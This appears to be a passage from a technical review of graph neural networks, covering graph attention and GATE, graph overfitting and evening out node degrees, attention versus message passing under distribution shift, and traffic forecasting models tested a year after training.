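|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8 | 100 |
| 2 | 52.8 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 32.1 | 99.9 |

GATE is a modified version of the GAT. A five-layer GAT labelled every training paper correctly but fewer than a third of the test papers.

Part of the explanation is the formula for the scores. In the version that transforms both nodes with the same weights, the score between nodes *u* and *v* is

$$e_{uv}=a\cdot\phi\big(W(h_u+h_v)\big)$$

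where *a* contains the attention parameters and *φ* is a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones. The softmax covers the node itself and its neighbours.

Suppose nodes A and B are linked and *Wh* is a single number, 1 for A and 2 for B. A's score is 2*a* with itself and 3*a* with B, while B's score is 4*a* with itself and 3*a* with A. A can ignore B only if *a* is negative, but B can ignore A only if *a* is positive. With *a* = 1, B gives itself 73% of the weight, while A gives itself only 27%.

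Mustafa and Burkholz show that this conflict arises for every individual feature, since one that weakens a link in one direction strengthens it in the other. Several features together can overcome the conflict if their values have opposite signs at the two nodes, but the attention parameters must then be large. A node with many different neighbours needs even more such features.

Training makes large attention parameters hard to reach. For each feature *i* in every layer *l* except the last, gradient descent with infinitely small steps keeps the following difference constant:

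$$\lVert W^{l}_{i}\rVert^2-(a^{l}_{i})^2-\lVert W^{l+1}_{i}\rVert^2=c$$

The first term is the squared size of the weights that produce the feature, and the last is the squared size of the weights that pass it on to the next layer. An attention parameter can therefore grow only if the weights before it grow or the weights after it shrink. Both sets of weights affect the size of the network's output, which limits how much they can change, particularly in deep networks. A one-layer GAT does not have this constraint, which is consistent with its near-perfect accuracy on the copying task. The conservation law is proved, but the argument that it explains why trained GATs fail is informal, though the experiments support it.

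GATE uses one set of attention parameters for a node's score with itself and another for its scores with its neighbours. In the example, suppose the first is 1 and the second is −1. A's scores are then 2 with itself and −3 with B, and B's are 4 with itself and −3 with A. Each node gives itself more than 99% of the attention weight, without large parameters. If the transformation weights are shared, the second set of attention parameters adds only one number per feature to each layer.

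The repaired GNN can still use the graph, unlike an MLP. When Mustafa and Burkholz generated labels that depended only on the neighbours' features, a version of GATE beat both versions of the GAT in all nine settings. For instance, with labels based on three rounds of message passing, a four-layer GATE reached 89.0% accuracy, compared with 75.9% for the GAT.

On real graphs, the size of GATE's advantage over GAT depends heavily on the rest of the network. On Roman-empire, a benchmark with a homophily of just 0.05, a plain GAT reached 26.10% accuracy, a plain MLP 65.12% and GATE 75.55%. Those networks had no normalisation and no skip connections, which carry a node's earlier state past a layer. In an established code base that includes both, GAT reached 80.87%. Variants that also keep each node's own state separate from its neighbours' reached 88.75% with GAT and 89.78% with GATE. Giving each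 node's own state another route through the network can therefore avoid much of the plain GAT's failure without changing the attention scores.

In *Gating and Learnable Temperature for Graph Attention Mechanisms*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose two other changes: a learned temperature that makes the attention weights more even or more concentrated, and a gate that reduces the influence of individual features. GATs with these changes outperformed standard GATs on most of ten benchmarks. But neither change lets a node control its own state and its neighbours' states separately. One version of the gate scales the combined result after averaging, and the other scales each node's message before it is sent. Both versions address noisy features more directly than useless edges.

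### Evening out the degrees

Since regular graphs did the least harm in the synthetic task, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues tried making real graphs more regular. They measured a graph's unevenness by counting each node's neighbours and dividing the standard deviation of the counts by their mean. On the road with sensors A, B, C and D, the counts are 1, 2, 2 and 1, and the ratio is 0.33. Linking A to D gives every sensor two neighbours and reduces the ratio to zero. For the 20-node star, the ratio is about 2.1.

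Their method adds edges between nodes with few neighbours until the ratio falls to 80% or 50% of its original value. It keeps all the original edges and marks each edge as original or added, so the GNN can treat the two differently. The table shows the result of the best of the four GNNs on each version of the data.

| Dataset | No edges | Best GNN, original graph | Best GNN, more even degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
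| Enzymes | 64.2 | 60.9 | 64.0 |
| D&D | 77.5 | 74.5 | 77.1 |
| Proteins | 74.1 | 73.9 | 76.7 |
| NCI1 | 72.8 | 80.5 | 83.1 |
| mol-hiv | 69.5 | 80.5 | 82.4 |

Evening out the node degrees raised the average score of every GNN on all 11 datasets tested, by 0.4 to 4.6 points. On Proteins, where the original graph had given no benefit, the modified graph helped, which suggests that the edges contained information the GNNs had not been able to use. But on Enzymes and D&D, where graph overfitting was worst, no GNN beat the model without edges even after the change.

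More even degrees may not be the only cause of the gains. The added edges also shorten the paths between distant atoms, and on Proteins the accuracy kept rising until every pair of nodes was linked. The researchers could also choose the better of two levels of evening out the degrees for each dataset, which gave the modified graphs another advantage.

Regular graphs unrelated to the data also indicate what regularity alone contributes. *Position*, a 2025 critique of graph-learning benchmarks also co-written by Bechler-Speicher, replaced the bonds in three molecular datasets with Cayley graphs. *Cayley Graph Propagation* (2024) describes these as sparse but well-connected graphs in which every node has four neighbours. On mol-hiv, three GNNs scored 67.2–69.7 with the real bonds, 67.8–68.6 with the Cayley graph and 63.8 without edges. On mol-bbbp, the Cayley graph lowered all three scores,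 from 64.1–66.7 to 58.4–61.6.

The small differences on mol-hiv are uncertain because each model was run only three times. In a larger study, Coupette and colleagues found that the real bonds there were significantly better than random edges. The mol-bbbp results also show that replacing informative edges with a regular graph can do harm. Adding edges while keeping the original ones is safer.

Other proposals change the training. *Enhancing Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports that GNNs that learn from one another during training are less prone to graph overfitting. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues suggest penalising the neighbour weights when the graph is known to matter little. In the linear example, multiplying *w*₂² by 100 in the quantity that training minimises would reduce the ratio of *w*₂ to *w*₁ from 5 to 0.05. The GNN's score for the star would then be about 8.0, close to the true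 sum of 8.5. But the right penalty depends on how useful the neighbours are, and a strong one would also suppress helpful edges.

### The empty-graph test

The simplest precaution is to also train the model without edges and compare the results. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues recommend always doing this, and *Position* argues that every graph benchmark should report a tuned baseline that uses only node features. *Revisiting the Necessity of Graph Learning* (2024) identifies a group of real benchmarks that an MLP does not solve, so substantial improvement on them requires a graph.

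To test whether the edges help, a GNN should be compared with the same network with the edges removed. *Rethinking GNNs and Missing Features* (2026) instead compares a GNN with an MLP on a synthetic dataset, where the GNN scores 0.983 and the MLP 0.752. A gap that large leaves little doubt that the edges help, but a gap of two or three points between separate architectures could come from their other components or from tuning.

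More seriously, the test can miss a failure under distribution shift. Suppose a linear GNN is trained on graphs with five neighbours per node, and the same model is trained without edges. Both can be perfect on new graphs of that kind, even though only the one with edges fails on star graphs. A developer can detect the difference by changing the edges of the test graphs without retraining. If the label should not depend on the edges but the predictions change, the model is using edges it should ignore. If the edges may matter, the developer needs to test on labelled graphs with the kinds of structure the model will meet in use, including hubs if the training graphs have none.

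## Whether attention withstands shifts on graphs better than message passing

A GNN can fail when a graph's edges change, even if its nodes look the same. Global attention does not need the edges, so it might be more robust. Niv and Rabin tested this on four graph-classification tasks and found that a hybrid of attention and message passing was much more accurate out of distribution than a GNN. But the hybrid had extra inputs describing the graph, which may explain much of its advantage. On unseen power grids, a hybrid of the same design had the largest errors of all the models tested.

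### The case for attention

One argument for attention is that some labels depend on a large part of the graph. Niv and Rabin consider message passing practical only over two or three edges, while a single attention layer connects every pair of nodes.

But when nearby nodes hold most of the useful information, attention may give too much weight to distant ones, a problem Niv and Rabin call over-globalising. Suppose a node has five informative neighbours in a graph of 100 nodes. For the neighbours to receive as much attention as the other 94 nodes combined, their scores must be higher by log(94/5), or about 2.9. In a graph of 1,000 nodes, the difference must be about 5.3. A GNN gets each node's neighbours from the graph, so it does not have to learn this preference. Adding a virtual node that exchanges messages with all the others can also give a GNN global information, with less computation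 than attention.

A second argument for attention is that it can focus on the relevant parts of a graph and skip the rest. However, the model learns what is relevant from the training data, so a spurious correlation can direct its attention to the wrong nodes after a shift. Softmax also gives every node some weight, so attention can't skip any node completely.

The third argument is that message passing loses distant information through over-squashing. It can also cause over-smoothing, in which node states become more alike with each layer of averaging. Both problems occur during training, so they should reduce in-distribution accuracy too. They should widen the generalisation gap under shift only if the new graphs require information from further away, for example because those graphs are larger.

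### Four tasks from the GOOD benchmark

Gui, Li and colleagues (2022) introduced *GOOD*, a benchmark of 11 graph datasets for testing models under distribution shift. For each dataset, they chose one or two properties that should not determine the label, such as the size of a molecule. For each property, they made three versions of the dataset, one with covariate shift, one with concept shift and one with no shift, which gives 51 versions in total.

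Niv and Rabin used four of the covariate-shift versions:

- **Coloured digits.** This is the handwritten-digit task that illustrated the generalisation gap earlier, with five colours in training and another in the test.
- **Larger motif graphs.** Each graph joins a small pattern, or motif, to a base graph. The model has to tell whether the motif is a house, a cycle or a crane. The test graphs have larger bases than the training graphs.
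- **New base graphs.** The task is the same, but the bases are wheels, trees and ladders in training and paths in the test.
- **Longer sentences.** The model decides whether a sentence is positive or negative from a graph of its grammar. According to *Score-based Conditional Out-of-Distribution Augmentation for Graph Covariate Shift* (2024), the training graphs have 1–7 nodes and the test graphs 15–56.

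Two of these tasks are synthetic and a third uses graphs made from images. Only the sentences are natural data with inherent graph structure, though a parser produces their graphs. However, artificial data make the shift easier to control. *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (2023) argues that GOOD can separate covariate from concept shift properly only in synthetic datasets or by adding synthetic features.

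### Three backbones

A backbone is the network to which a training method is applied. Niv and Rabin compared three. The first, vGIN, is a GNN that sums the states of each node's neighbours and also has a virtual node. The second uses only attention. The third, GPS, runs message passing and attention side by side in every layer and combines the results:

$$X^{\ell+1}=\mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{GIN}(X^{\ell},A)+\mathrm{Attention}(X^{\ell})\big)$$

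Here *X* contains the states of all nodes at layer *ℓ*, *A* contains the edges, and GIN is the message-passing step from vGIN without the virtual node.

The backbones had similar numbers of weights, between 2.7 and 2.9 million for the digits and between 3.6 and 4.3 million for the other tasks. Their depths differed much more, with three or four layers for vGIN, four or five for pure attention, and seven or ten for GPS, according to the published settings.

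The table shows accuracy in per cent under standard training, with the in-distribution score first and the out-of-distribution score second. Each figure is an average over four runs.

| Task | vGIN | Pure attention | GPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 78.8 / 28.7 | 46.4 / 23.4 | 89.3 / 87.0 |
| Larger motif graphs | 90.9 / 37.2 | 93.0 / 88.3 | 93.0 / 84.2 |
| New base graphs | 92.9 / 47.2 | 93.6 / 92.5 | 93.5 / 92.2 |
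| Longer sentences | 89.8 / 69.6 | 86.2 / 78.2 | 86.6 / 80.9 |

GPS was the steadiest of the three, with more than 80% accuracy after every shift. Pure attention did slightly better than GPS on the motif tasks but failed on the digits, even in-distribution. All three were about equally accurate in-distribution on the motif tasks, so an in-distribution test would not have revealed vGIN's weakness. Its 37.2% accuracy on larger graphs is close to the 33.3% expected from guessing among three motifs.

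### Changing the training method

Niv and Rabin also trained each backbone with six domain-generalisation algorithms. These divide the training data into environments, such as one for each colour. IRM looks for features that the same classifier can use in every environment, VREx reduces differences in loss between environments, and GroupDRO concentrates training on the environment with the highest loss. DANN and Coral make the network's internal representations of different environments more alike. Mixup trains on blends of examples.

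The table shows the lowest and highest out-of-distribution accuracy across all seven training methods, including standard training.

| Task | vGIN | Pure attention | GPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 26.0–29.9 | 22.7–41.1 | 56.4–89.3 |
| Larger motif graphs | 33.9–54.2 | 81.7–89.7 | 65.1–84.2 |
| New base graphs | 35.1–58.7 | 65.0–92.8 | 68.0–92.2 |
| Longer sentences | 65.0–77.6 | 75.5–79.5 | 78.8–81.1 |

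Even when trained with the best method for each task, vGIN was less accurate than GPS with standard training. The special training methods rarely helped GPS and sometimes made it much less accurate. Mixup reduced its accuracy on the digits from 87.0% to 56.4%, and VREx reduced its accuracy on new base graphs from 92.2% to 68.0%. Gui and colleagues had also found that most such methods did about as well as standard training.

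Niv and Rabin measured the distance between each network's representations of in-distribution and out-of-distribution graphs. Under standard training, the distance for the digits was 0.005 with GPS, 0.060 with vGIN and 0.203 with pure attention, and the networks with smaller distances were more accurate. DANN reduced the distance for pure attention to 0.038, but accuracy on the new colour stayed at about 23%. It had made the representations of the two sets of digits more alike overall without making them more useful for telling the digits apart.

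### A stronger message-passing baseline

vGIN was a weak representative of message passing on three of the four tasks. The GNNs that Gui and colleagues trained for the original benchmark did much better, as this comparison of out-of-distribution accuracy shows. In every case, the researchers chose the final model by its in-distribution accuracy.

| Task | vGIN, Niv and Rabin | GNN, Gui and colleagues | GPS |
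|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 28.7 | 26.9 | 87.0 |
| Larger motif graphs | 37.2 | 51.3 | 84.2 |
| New base graphs | 47.2 | 70.0 | 92.2 |
| Longer sentences | 69.6 | 77.8 | 80.9 |

The stronger baseline reduces GPS's lead by about 30% on larger motif graphs, 50% on new base graphs and 70% on longer sentences. Gui and colleagues left out the virtual node for the motifs because it interfered with training. They used one for the sentences, so other differences in training must explain the gap between the two baselines there. When they selected their model using a separate set of shifted sentences, its accuracy rose to 81.3%, slightly above that of GPS, which was not selected this way.

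GPS's lead therefore remains large on the artificial tasks but is small on the natural one.

### What positional encodings reveal

The attention models also had an input that vGIN apparently lacked. Niv and Rabin describe random-walk positional encodings for pure attention and GPS, but not for vGIN. These encodings give each node the probabilities that a random walk along the edges that starts there will be back after a given number of steps.

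Such probabilities can reveal structure that ordinary message passing cannot detect. For example, suppose one graph is two separate triangles and another is a ring of six nodes. Every node has two neighbours, so if the nodes have identical features, a GNN gives them all the same state. But a walker returns to its starting node after three steps with probability 1/4 in a triangle and 0 in the ring.

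Niv and Rabin argue that graph Transformers can distinguish more graphs than message passing can, but Stoll, Müller and Morris (2025) prove in *Generalizable Insights for Graph Transformers in Theory and Practice* that this advantage depends on the encodings. Without any encoding beyond the edges, their Transformer can distinguish exactly the same graphs as the 1-WL test, which repeatedly relabels each node using its current label and those of its neighbours. Ordinary GNNs cannot distinguish any graphs that this test cannot. Random-walk encodings add information that the test misses, but they fail to separate some trees that the test can.

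In the motif tasks, the encodings may contain much of the answer before any attention is applied. The house motif is a square with a triangle for a roof. In a house on its own, a random walk from the top of the roof has a 1/9 probability of being back there after three steps. That probability is zero in cycles of more than three nodes and in the paths used as test bases. Joining the house to a base changes some of these values but leaves the triangle intact, so the probability at the top of the roof stays above zero.

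The encodings could also explain the good results on larger graphs. Niv and Rabin attribute these results to attention's long range, but the label depends only on the motif, regardless of the base's size. Their encodings have five numbers per node. If these are the return probabilities after one to five steps, they depend only on the graph within about two edges of the node, so they stay almost the same when a distant part of the graph grows. The pure attention model does not receive the edges directly, so all its information about the motif's shape comes from the encodings.

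This explanation is less complete for the digits. Pure attention also had the encodings there, but reached only 46.4% even on familiar colours. GPS may need message passing, encodings and attention together, or only the first two. Testing a GNN with the same encodings and depth would show which. For the motifs, testing a per-node MLP with the encodings would show whether the nodes need to exchange information at all.

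The choice of encoding can greatly affect generalisation even when the architecture stays the same. Stoll and colleagues trained one Transformer to find bridges, which are edges whose removal would split a graph, and tested it on larger graphs. It scored 55 out of 100 with only the edges, 87 with return probabilities, and 99 with the probabilities of walking between every pair of nodes. The encoding mattered less on another task, finding the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects all nodes, where scores with five encodings ranged from 91 to 96.

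In this second task, the Transformer was trained on graphs of 16 nodes and scored about 85 on graphs of 256 nodes. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (2026) reproduced its result on graphs of 64 nodes, with scores of 96.2–96.7. Graph Transformers can therefore generalise to much larger graphs, although the comparison of encodings does not show that they do so better than message passing.

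### Local attention and the order of operations

*Investigating Out-of-Distribution Generalization of GNNs* (Guo, Guo et al., 2024) changed one part of a GNN at a time, using 11 of GOOD's node-classification tests. The nodes included papers, web pages and members of a gaming network. The baseline was a GCN, which gives neighbours fixed weights. Replacing these with learned weights produced a graph attention network (GAT).

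The GAT was more accurate than the GCN out of distribution on 10 of the 11 tests, and the difference was statistically significant on seven. Its lead was at most 0.6 percentage points under covariate shift but reached 2.9 points under concept shift, where a property such as a paper's date was linked to certain labels only in training. The table shows out-of-distribution accuracy for some of the tests. For the gaming network, it shows a different score, on which random guessing would get 50.

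| Test | GCN | GAT | MLP first, then averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, number of links, covariate shift | 56.1 | 56.1 | 56.1 |
| Arxiv, date, covariate shift | 70.4 | 71.0 | 70.7 |
| Cora, number of links, concept shift | 62.5 | 63.9 | 64.1 |
| Arxiv, date, concept shift | 62.5 | 65.0 | 65.1 |
| Arxiv, number of links, concept shift | 60.1 | 63.1 | 65.4 |
| Twitch, language, concept shift | 45.1 | 44.1 | 44.1 |

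The last column is for a model without attention. It applies an MLP to each node and then does all the averaging over neighbours, whereas an ordinary GCN alternates between averaging and transforming the result with learned weights. The model did better than the GCN on nine of the 11 tests. When all the averaging came before the MLP, it beat the GCN on only five. The order of operations can therefore matter as much as attention.

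Guo and colleagues also removed the linear classifier that many GNNs have after their last message-passing layer, which improved the GCN on eight tests. They suggested that the extra weights overfit to the labels in the training data, but did not test this explanation separately.

Attention's advantage largely disappeared in a second comparison, where every model ended with a message-passing layer instead of a linear classifier. The GAT beat the GCN on only five of the 11 tests. The researchers had also tuned the models again, so the new final layer may not fully explain the change. A new model that combined attention with an MLP before the averaging was the best of the seven models on nine of the tests, although sometimes by less than 0.1 points.

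To explain the benefit of attention, Guo and colleagues prove that a similar way of weighting neighbours can be seen as a step towards keeping useful information while discarding noise. They acknowledge that the connection to GATs and to out-of-distribution accuracy is a conjecture. GATs do not attend to distant nodes, so these experiments cannot show whether global attention helps.

### Theory for a changing graph

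Wu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Supercharging Graph Transformers with Advective Diffusion*, compared global attention and message passing mathematically. In their model, the node states *Z* change continuously:

$$\frac{dZ}{dt}=(C+\beta V-I)\,Z$$

The matrix *C* contains the attention weights between all pairs of nodes, *V* is the graph's adjacency matrix, rescaled by the number of neighbours, and *I* is the identity matrix. The coefficient *β* sets the strength of the edge term, so with *β* = 0 the model uses attention alone. Replacing *C* + *βV* with *V* gives a simple form of message passing.

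Wu and colleagues prove that the generalisation gap has an upper bound with three parts: the ordinary error from limited training data, the change in the node states when the graph changes, and the change in the labels. For pure attention, the second part is zero, because the model does not use the graph. This is an advantage if the labels do not depend on the edges, but otherwise the model lacks information it needs.

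For message passing, let *δ* be the size of the change in *V*, and *T* the time for which the process runs. The theorem bounds the change in the node states by a constant times

$$\delta\,e^{\delta T}$$

For the combined model, suitable weights can make the change shrink as fast as any chosen power of *δ*. The theorem shows that such weights exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them.

The exponential bound can overstate how fragile message passing is. With the symmetric version of *V* used in the combined model, message passing cannot increase the overall size of the states. A standard argument then limits the change in the states to *δT* times their initial size. With *δ* = 1 and *T* = 3, the exponential formula gives about 20 and the linear one gives 3, before constant factors. Wu and colleagues also note that their bound does not imply that the error will grow exponentially.

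In simulations that followed the theory's assumptions, the squared error of message passing grew faster than in proportion to the change in the graph. Squared error would grow this way even if the states changed only in proportion to the graph change. Pure attention was stable but less accurate than the combined model, whose error stayed low.

The results on real data are more mixed. The table shows accuracy on papers published after those in the training data, a score for gaming networks from other regions, and the error in predicting gene activity on new protein networks. Higher is better except in the last column.

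| Model | Papers from 2018 | Papers from 2020 | Gaming networks | Protein error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 49.9 | 46.8 | 61.1 | 0.67 |
| GCN | 50.1 | 46.5 | 59.8 | 1.31 |
| GAT | 51.6 | 46.5 | 59.1 | 1.06 |
| GRAND, message passing | 52.5 | 48.0 | 61.7 | – |
| GPS | 51.1 | 46.5 | 62.1 | 0.67 |
| Combined model | 53.4 | 49.6 | 62.5 | 0.57 |

GPS did no better than the GCN on papers from 2020, and GRAND, which uses message passing without global attention, did better than both. On the protein networks, GPS had about half the error of the GCN, but so did the MLP, which ignores the graph. Wu and colleagues found that *β* = 0 could give the best results on this task. GPS's advantage over the GCN may therefore come from avoiding overfitting to the graph rather than from finding useful distant nodes. GraphTrans, another graph Transformer, had the highest error, at 3.20.

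### Power grids with new layouts

Power grids should suit global attention, because a change in demand at one point can affect voltages throughout the grid. In *MxGPS*, Papaioannou, Tsantilas and colleagues (2026) trained models to calculate these voltages on standard test grids with 14 to 300 buses, or connection points. In each of three experiments, the models learned from six grids and were tested on two unseen ones. The three experiments used four different unseen grids in total.

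The table gives the MAE of the voltage as a percentage of its nominal value. GNS and GNS-kit are GNNs that apply attention only along the grid's connections.

| Model | Known grids | Unseen grids |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.43 | 1.95 |
| GAT | 0.27 | 2.12 |
| GNS | 0.22 | 2.00 |
| GNS-kit | 0.64 | 1.87 |
| GPS | 0.23 | 3.40 |
| MxGPS | 2.18 | 3.03 |

GPS was among the most accurate models on known grids but the least accurate on unseen ones. On known grids, its error for the voltage's angle, another quantity the models had to predict, was about a third of that of the next-best GNN. Global attention may have helped it there, but what it learned did not transfer, especially to large grids. On the unseen grid with 162 buses, GPS had an error of 6.46%, compared with 3.04% for the GCN. But on the unseen grid with 24 buses, its error was 0.37%, compared with 0.53% for the GCN.

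GPS also received random-walk encodings and encodings based on the grid's overall structure, so positional encodings do not guarantee robustness. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of attention, because GPS had 820,000 weights and the GCN only 69,000. Papaioannou and colleagues also used a single fixed random seed.

MxGPS is a proposed solution with two GPS branches, which learn to calculate voltages and to reconstruct the state of the grid from noisy measurements. Its voltage error rose by 39% on unseen grids, compared with 1,364% for GPS. But MxGPS started with an error almost ten times as large, and on average it was less accurate on unseen grids than every model except GPS. It had the lowest error on the unseen 162-bus grid, at 2.30%, and the lowest average error on unseen grids in the measurement task.

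Papaioannou and colleagues attribute the smaller increase to learning both tasks together. But MxGPS was also the only model trained with penalties for both violating the laws of power flow and predicting voltages outside the permitted range, so the second task may not be the cause. MxGPS's branches have the same architecture and settings as GPS, so training alone can greatly change how a hybrid responds to a new graph.

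## Forecasting a city one year later

Most forecasting models face a milder shift than a move to a new power grid, because they keep running in the same city while its traffic, habits and roads change. Standard traffic benchmarks hardly measure this shift, since they test a model within weeks of its training data. On ST-OOD, a benchmark that also tests models a year later, a plain per-node MLP had the worst average rank of 13 models in the training year but the second best in the later one. This is probably because many of the other models had memorised how each sensor used to behave.

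### Six datasets and thirteen models

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Generalization Ability of Spatiotemporal Model in Urban Scenario*, trained each model on the earlier part of one year. They tested it on a later part of that year and on the same dates a year later, so the difference between the two scores cannot be due to the season. The traffic data were recorded every five minutes and the other data every hour.

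| Dataset | Places | Training year | Later year | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic flow, California | 170 | 2016 | 2017 | relations between places |
| Traffic speed, New York | 139 | 2019 | 2020 | relations between places |
| Pedestrians, Zurich | 99 | 2019 | 2020 | relations between places |
| Shared bikes, Chicago | 609 | 2019 | 2020 | relations between places |
| Taxi trips, Chicago | 77 | 2013 | 2014 | timing |
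| 311 calls, New York | 71 | 2019 | 2020 | timing |

The last column follows Wang and colleagues' classification, which uses two measures. Kendall's τ compares rankings, so it is high if places that were busier than their neighbours in the first year are still busier in the second. Dynamic time warping aligns two curves as closely as possible by stretching or compressing them in time, then measures the remaining difference. New York's 311 calls are non-emergency requests to the city, such as noise complaints. In 2020, the number of calls over time changed, but the relations between districts barely did. In Zurich, the timing of pedestrian traffic stayed fairly stable while the relations between counting points changed, probably in part because more people worked from home.

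Three of the models neither have parameters for individual places nor use data from other places: an MLP, a recurrent network (LSTM) and WaveNet, a convolutional network for sequences. The other ten do one or both. STID (Spatial-Temporal Identity) is an MLP applied to each sensor separately, with learned vectors for the time and a node embedding, which is a learned vector for each sensor. The benchmark's MLP is STID without the node embeddings. STGCN combines message passing with convolutions over time, Graph WaveNet uses both a given and a learned graph, and STAEformer is a Transformer with learned vectors for the sensors.

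The table shows the MAE for five models, averaged over forecasts one to twelve steps ahead. The training year comes first and the later year second.

| Dataset | MLP | STID | STGCN | Graph WaveNet | STAEformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic flow | 16.07 / 16.23 | 14.27 / 36.76 | 15.76 / 69.17 | 14.66 / 25.41 | 13.52 / 31.39 |
| Traffic speed | 5.26 / 4.47 | 4.65 / 6.19 | 4.68 / 7.46 | 4.77 / 6.79 | 4.70 / 6.15 |
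| Pedestrians | 33.36 / 36.39 | 27.85 / 38.54 | 32.06 / 54.53 | 29.98 / 48.53 | 28.65 / 41.85 |
| Shared bikes | 1.37 / 1.92 | 1.30 / 1.91 | 1.30 / 2.08 | 1.29 / 2.04 | 1.32 / 2.14 |
| Taxi trips | 16.47 / 22.22 | 13.73 / 19.74 | 14.58 / 22.99 | 13.74 / 20.97 | 13.83 / 21.78 |
| 311 calls | 2.19 / 2.69 | 2.09 / 2.61 | 2.14 / 2.61 | 2.06 / 2.60 | 2.09 / 2.64 |
| Average rank among 13 | 12.33 / 4.33 | 3.67 / 3.67 | 8.33 / 10.67 | 4.33 / 6.17 | 4.83 / 7.33 |

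STID had the best average rank in the later year, followed by the MLP. WaveNet also rose, from an average rank of 11.17 to 5.67, as did the LSTM, from 11.33 to 6.00. D²STGNN, a GNN, was the most accurate model in the training year, with an average rank of 2.50, but fell to seventh in the later year.

However, average ranks don't show the size of the errors, since a lead of 1% counts the same as a lead of 50%. STID came first even though its error on traffic flow more than doubled. The ranking also depends on the error measure. With percentage errors instead of the MAE, STID, D²STGNN and the three models without information about places had nearly equal average ranks in the later year, between 5.17 and 5.33.

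### Which changes favoured the MLP

On traffic flow, errors rose by only 1–2% in the later year for the MLP, WaveNet and the LSTM, but by at least 73% for the other ten models. On traffic speed, the three simple models became 13–15% more accurate, while the other ten became 31–59% less accurate. The later speeds come from May 2020, early in the pandemic, when lighter traffic may have been easier to forecast. The models with information about places could not benefit from this.

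The MLP had no such advantage on the other two datasets where relations between places changed. It tied with STID on shared bikes. On pedestrians, its MAE was 6% lower than STID's, but its root mean squared error (RMSE), which gives large errors more weight, was higher, at 63.10 against 61.02.

On taxi trips, where the timing changed most, STID's error a year later was 11% lower than the MLP's. Knowing that an area is in the city centre remains useful if the centre still has far more taxi trips than the suburbs, even when the total changes. On 311 calls, all 13 models had errors between 2.60 and 2.70 a year later, 22–27% higher than in the training year. Architecture made almost no difference there, presumably because every model had learned the old timing.

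The kind of shift therefore matters more than whether a model is simple or complex. But six datasets are few to base a general rule on, and the bike data fit this one poorly.

### What a node embedding remembers

STID's error on traffic flow rose from 14.27 to 36.76. It forecasts each sensor from that sensor's own record, with no message passing or attention between sensors, so its failure cannot come from relying too much on a node's neighbourhood, which Wang and colleagues argue can lead GNNs and Transformers to pick up spurious correlations. (They describe STID as assuming independent input features, but it treats the nodes, not the features, as independent.)

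For sensor *i*, STID and the benchmark's MLP compute

$$\hat y_i^{\text{STID}}=f(x_i,\,t,\,e_i),\qquad \hat y_i^{\text{MLP}}=g(x_i,\,t)$$

Here *x*ᵢ contains the sensor's recent readings, *t* the learned vectors for the time, and *e*ᵢ the node embedding. All sensors share *f*, but each has its own *e*ᵢ, where training can store facts about that sensor.

Suppose 40 cars a minute usually pass sensor B, and STID has learned to forecast the average of this usual level and the latest reading. On a busy day with a reading of 50, it predicts 45, which is a good forecast if traffic tends to return to normal. A model that repeats the latest reading would be 5 too high. Then a bypass opens and the usual level drops to 20. STID still uses the old level of 40, so with a reading of 20 it predicts (40 + 20)/2 = 30. This is 10 too high all day, while the model that repeats the latest reading is correct.

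Removing the embeddings tests this explanation directly because the rest of the architecture stays the same. The table shows how much the MAE changed when Wang and colleagues removed them.

| Dataset | Training year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic flow | +13% | −56% |
| Traffic speed | +13% | −28% |
| Pedestrians | +20% | −6% |
| Shared bikes | +5% | +1% |
| Taxi trips | +20% | +13% |
| 311 calls | +5% | +3% |

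The embeddings reduced the error on every dataset in the training year, as the learned sensor vectors did in the experiment with uniform averages. In the later year they greatly increased the error on traffic flow and speed, but still reduced it on taxi trips. Memorised node identity is therefore a separate cause of failure from the use of neighbours, and it can affect a per-node MLP as much as a GNN.

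The kind of shift again depends on a model's inputs. When the flow at B falls to 20 cars a minute, the MLP receives readings like those of many quieter sensors in its training data, so it faces at most a mild covariate shift. STID faces a concept shift, because its embedding of B still represents a busy road.

In the usual sense of the term, removing node embeddings strengthens a model's inductive bias. Without them, the MLP must use the same function for every sensor, whereas STID can treat each one differently. Wang and colleagues instead count the embeddings as an inductive bias, and conclude that simpler models generalise better because they have fewer such biases. The MLP held up on traffic flow because using one function kept it from learning sensor-specific patterns that later changed. The same restriction made it less accurate on taxi trips, where the location-specific patterns persisted.

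The choice between the two models depends on how likely a damaging shift is. On traffic flow, the embeddings reduced the MAE by 1.80 in the training year and raised it by 20.53 in the later one. If these were the only two possibilities, the MLP would have the lower expected error whenever the chance of the damaging shift was above 1.80/(1.80 + 20.53), or about 8%. On traffic speed, the threshold would be 26%. On taxi trips, STID was better in both years, so there is no reason to remove the embeddings.

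### Dropout on the embeddings

A compromise is to keep the embeddings but apply dropout to them during training. Dropout sets a random share of the numbers in a vector to zero at each training step, so the model cannot depend entirely on any of them. Wang and colleagues applied it to STID's node embeddings at rates from 0 to 0.5, in steps of 0.05.

On traffic flow, moderate dropout reduced the later-year RMSE from 54 to 24, below the MLP's 27.81. The training-year RMSE must have risen by about 3 points, because Wang and colleagues describe a slight loss of accuracy, although they also write that the RMSE "improved". Removing the embeddings raised the training-year RMSE by a similar amount, from 23.21 to 26.28. On traffic speed, dropout lowered the later-year RMSE by about 1 point and barely raised the training-year RMSE. Removing the embeddings lowered the later-year RMSE by 1.77 points but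 raised the training-year RMSE by 0.70.

These results support the idea that STID relied too heavily on its embeddings, but they probably overstate what dropout would achieve in practice. A developer has to choose the dropout rate before the later year's data are available, and in both datasets little or no dropout performs best on the training year's data.

Dropout also substantially reduced Graph WaveNet's error on traffic flow in the later year, with little effect on its error in the training year. A small amount also helped on traffic speed. These results separate the effects of sensor identity and neighbour use less clearly than those for STID, because Graph WaveNet uses its embeddings to decide which sensors to combine. Dropout may have weakened false patterns learned for individual sensors, false links between them, or both.

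### Whether neighbours add to the damage

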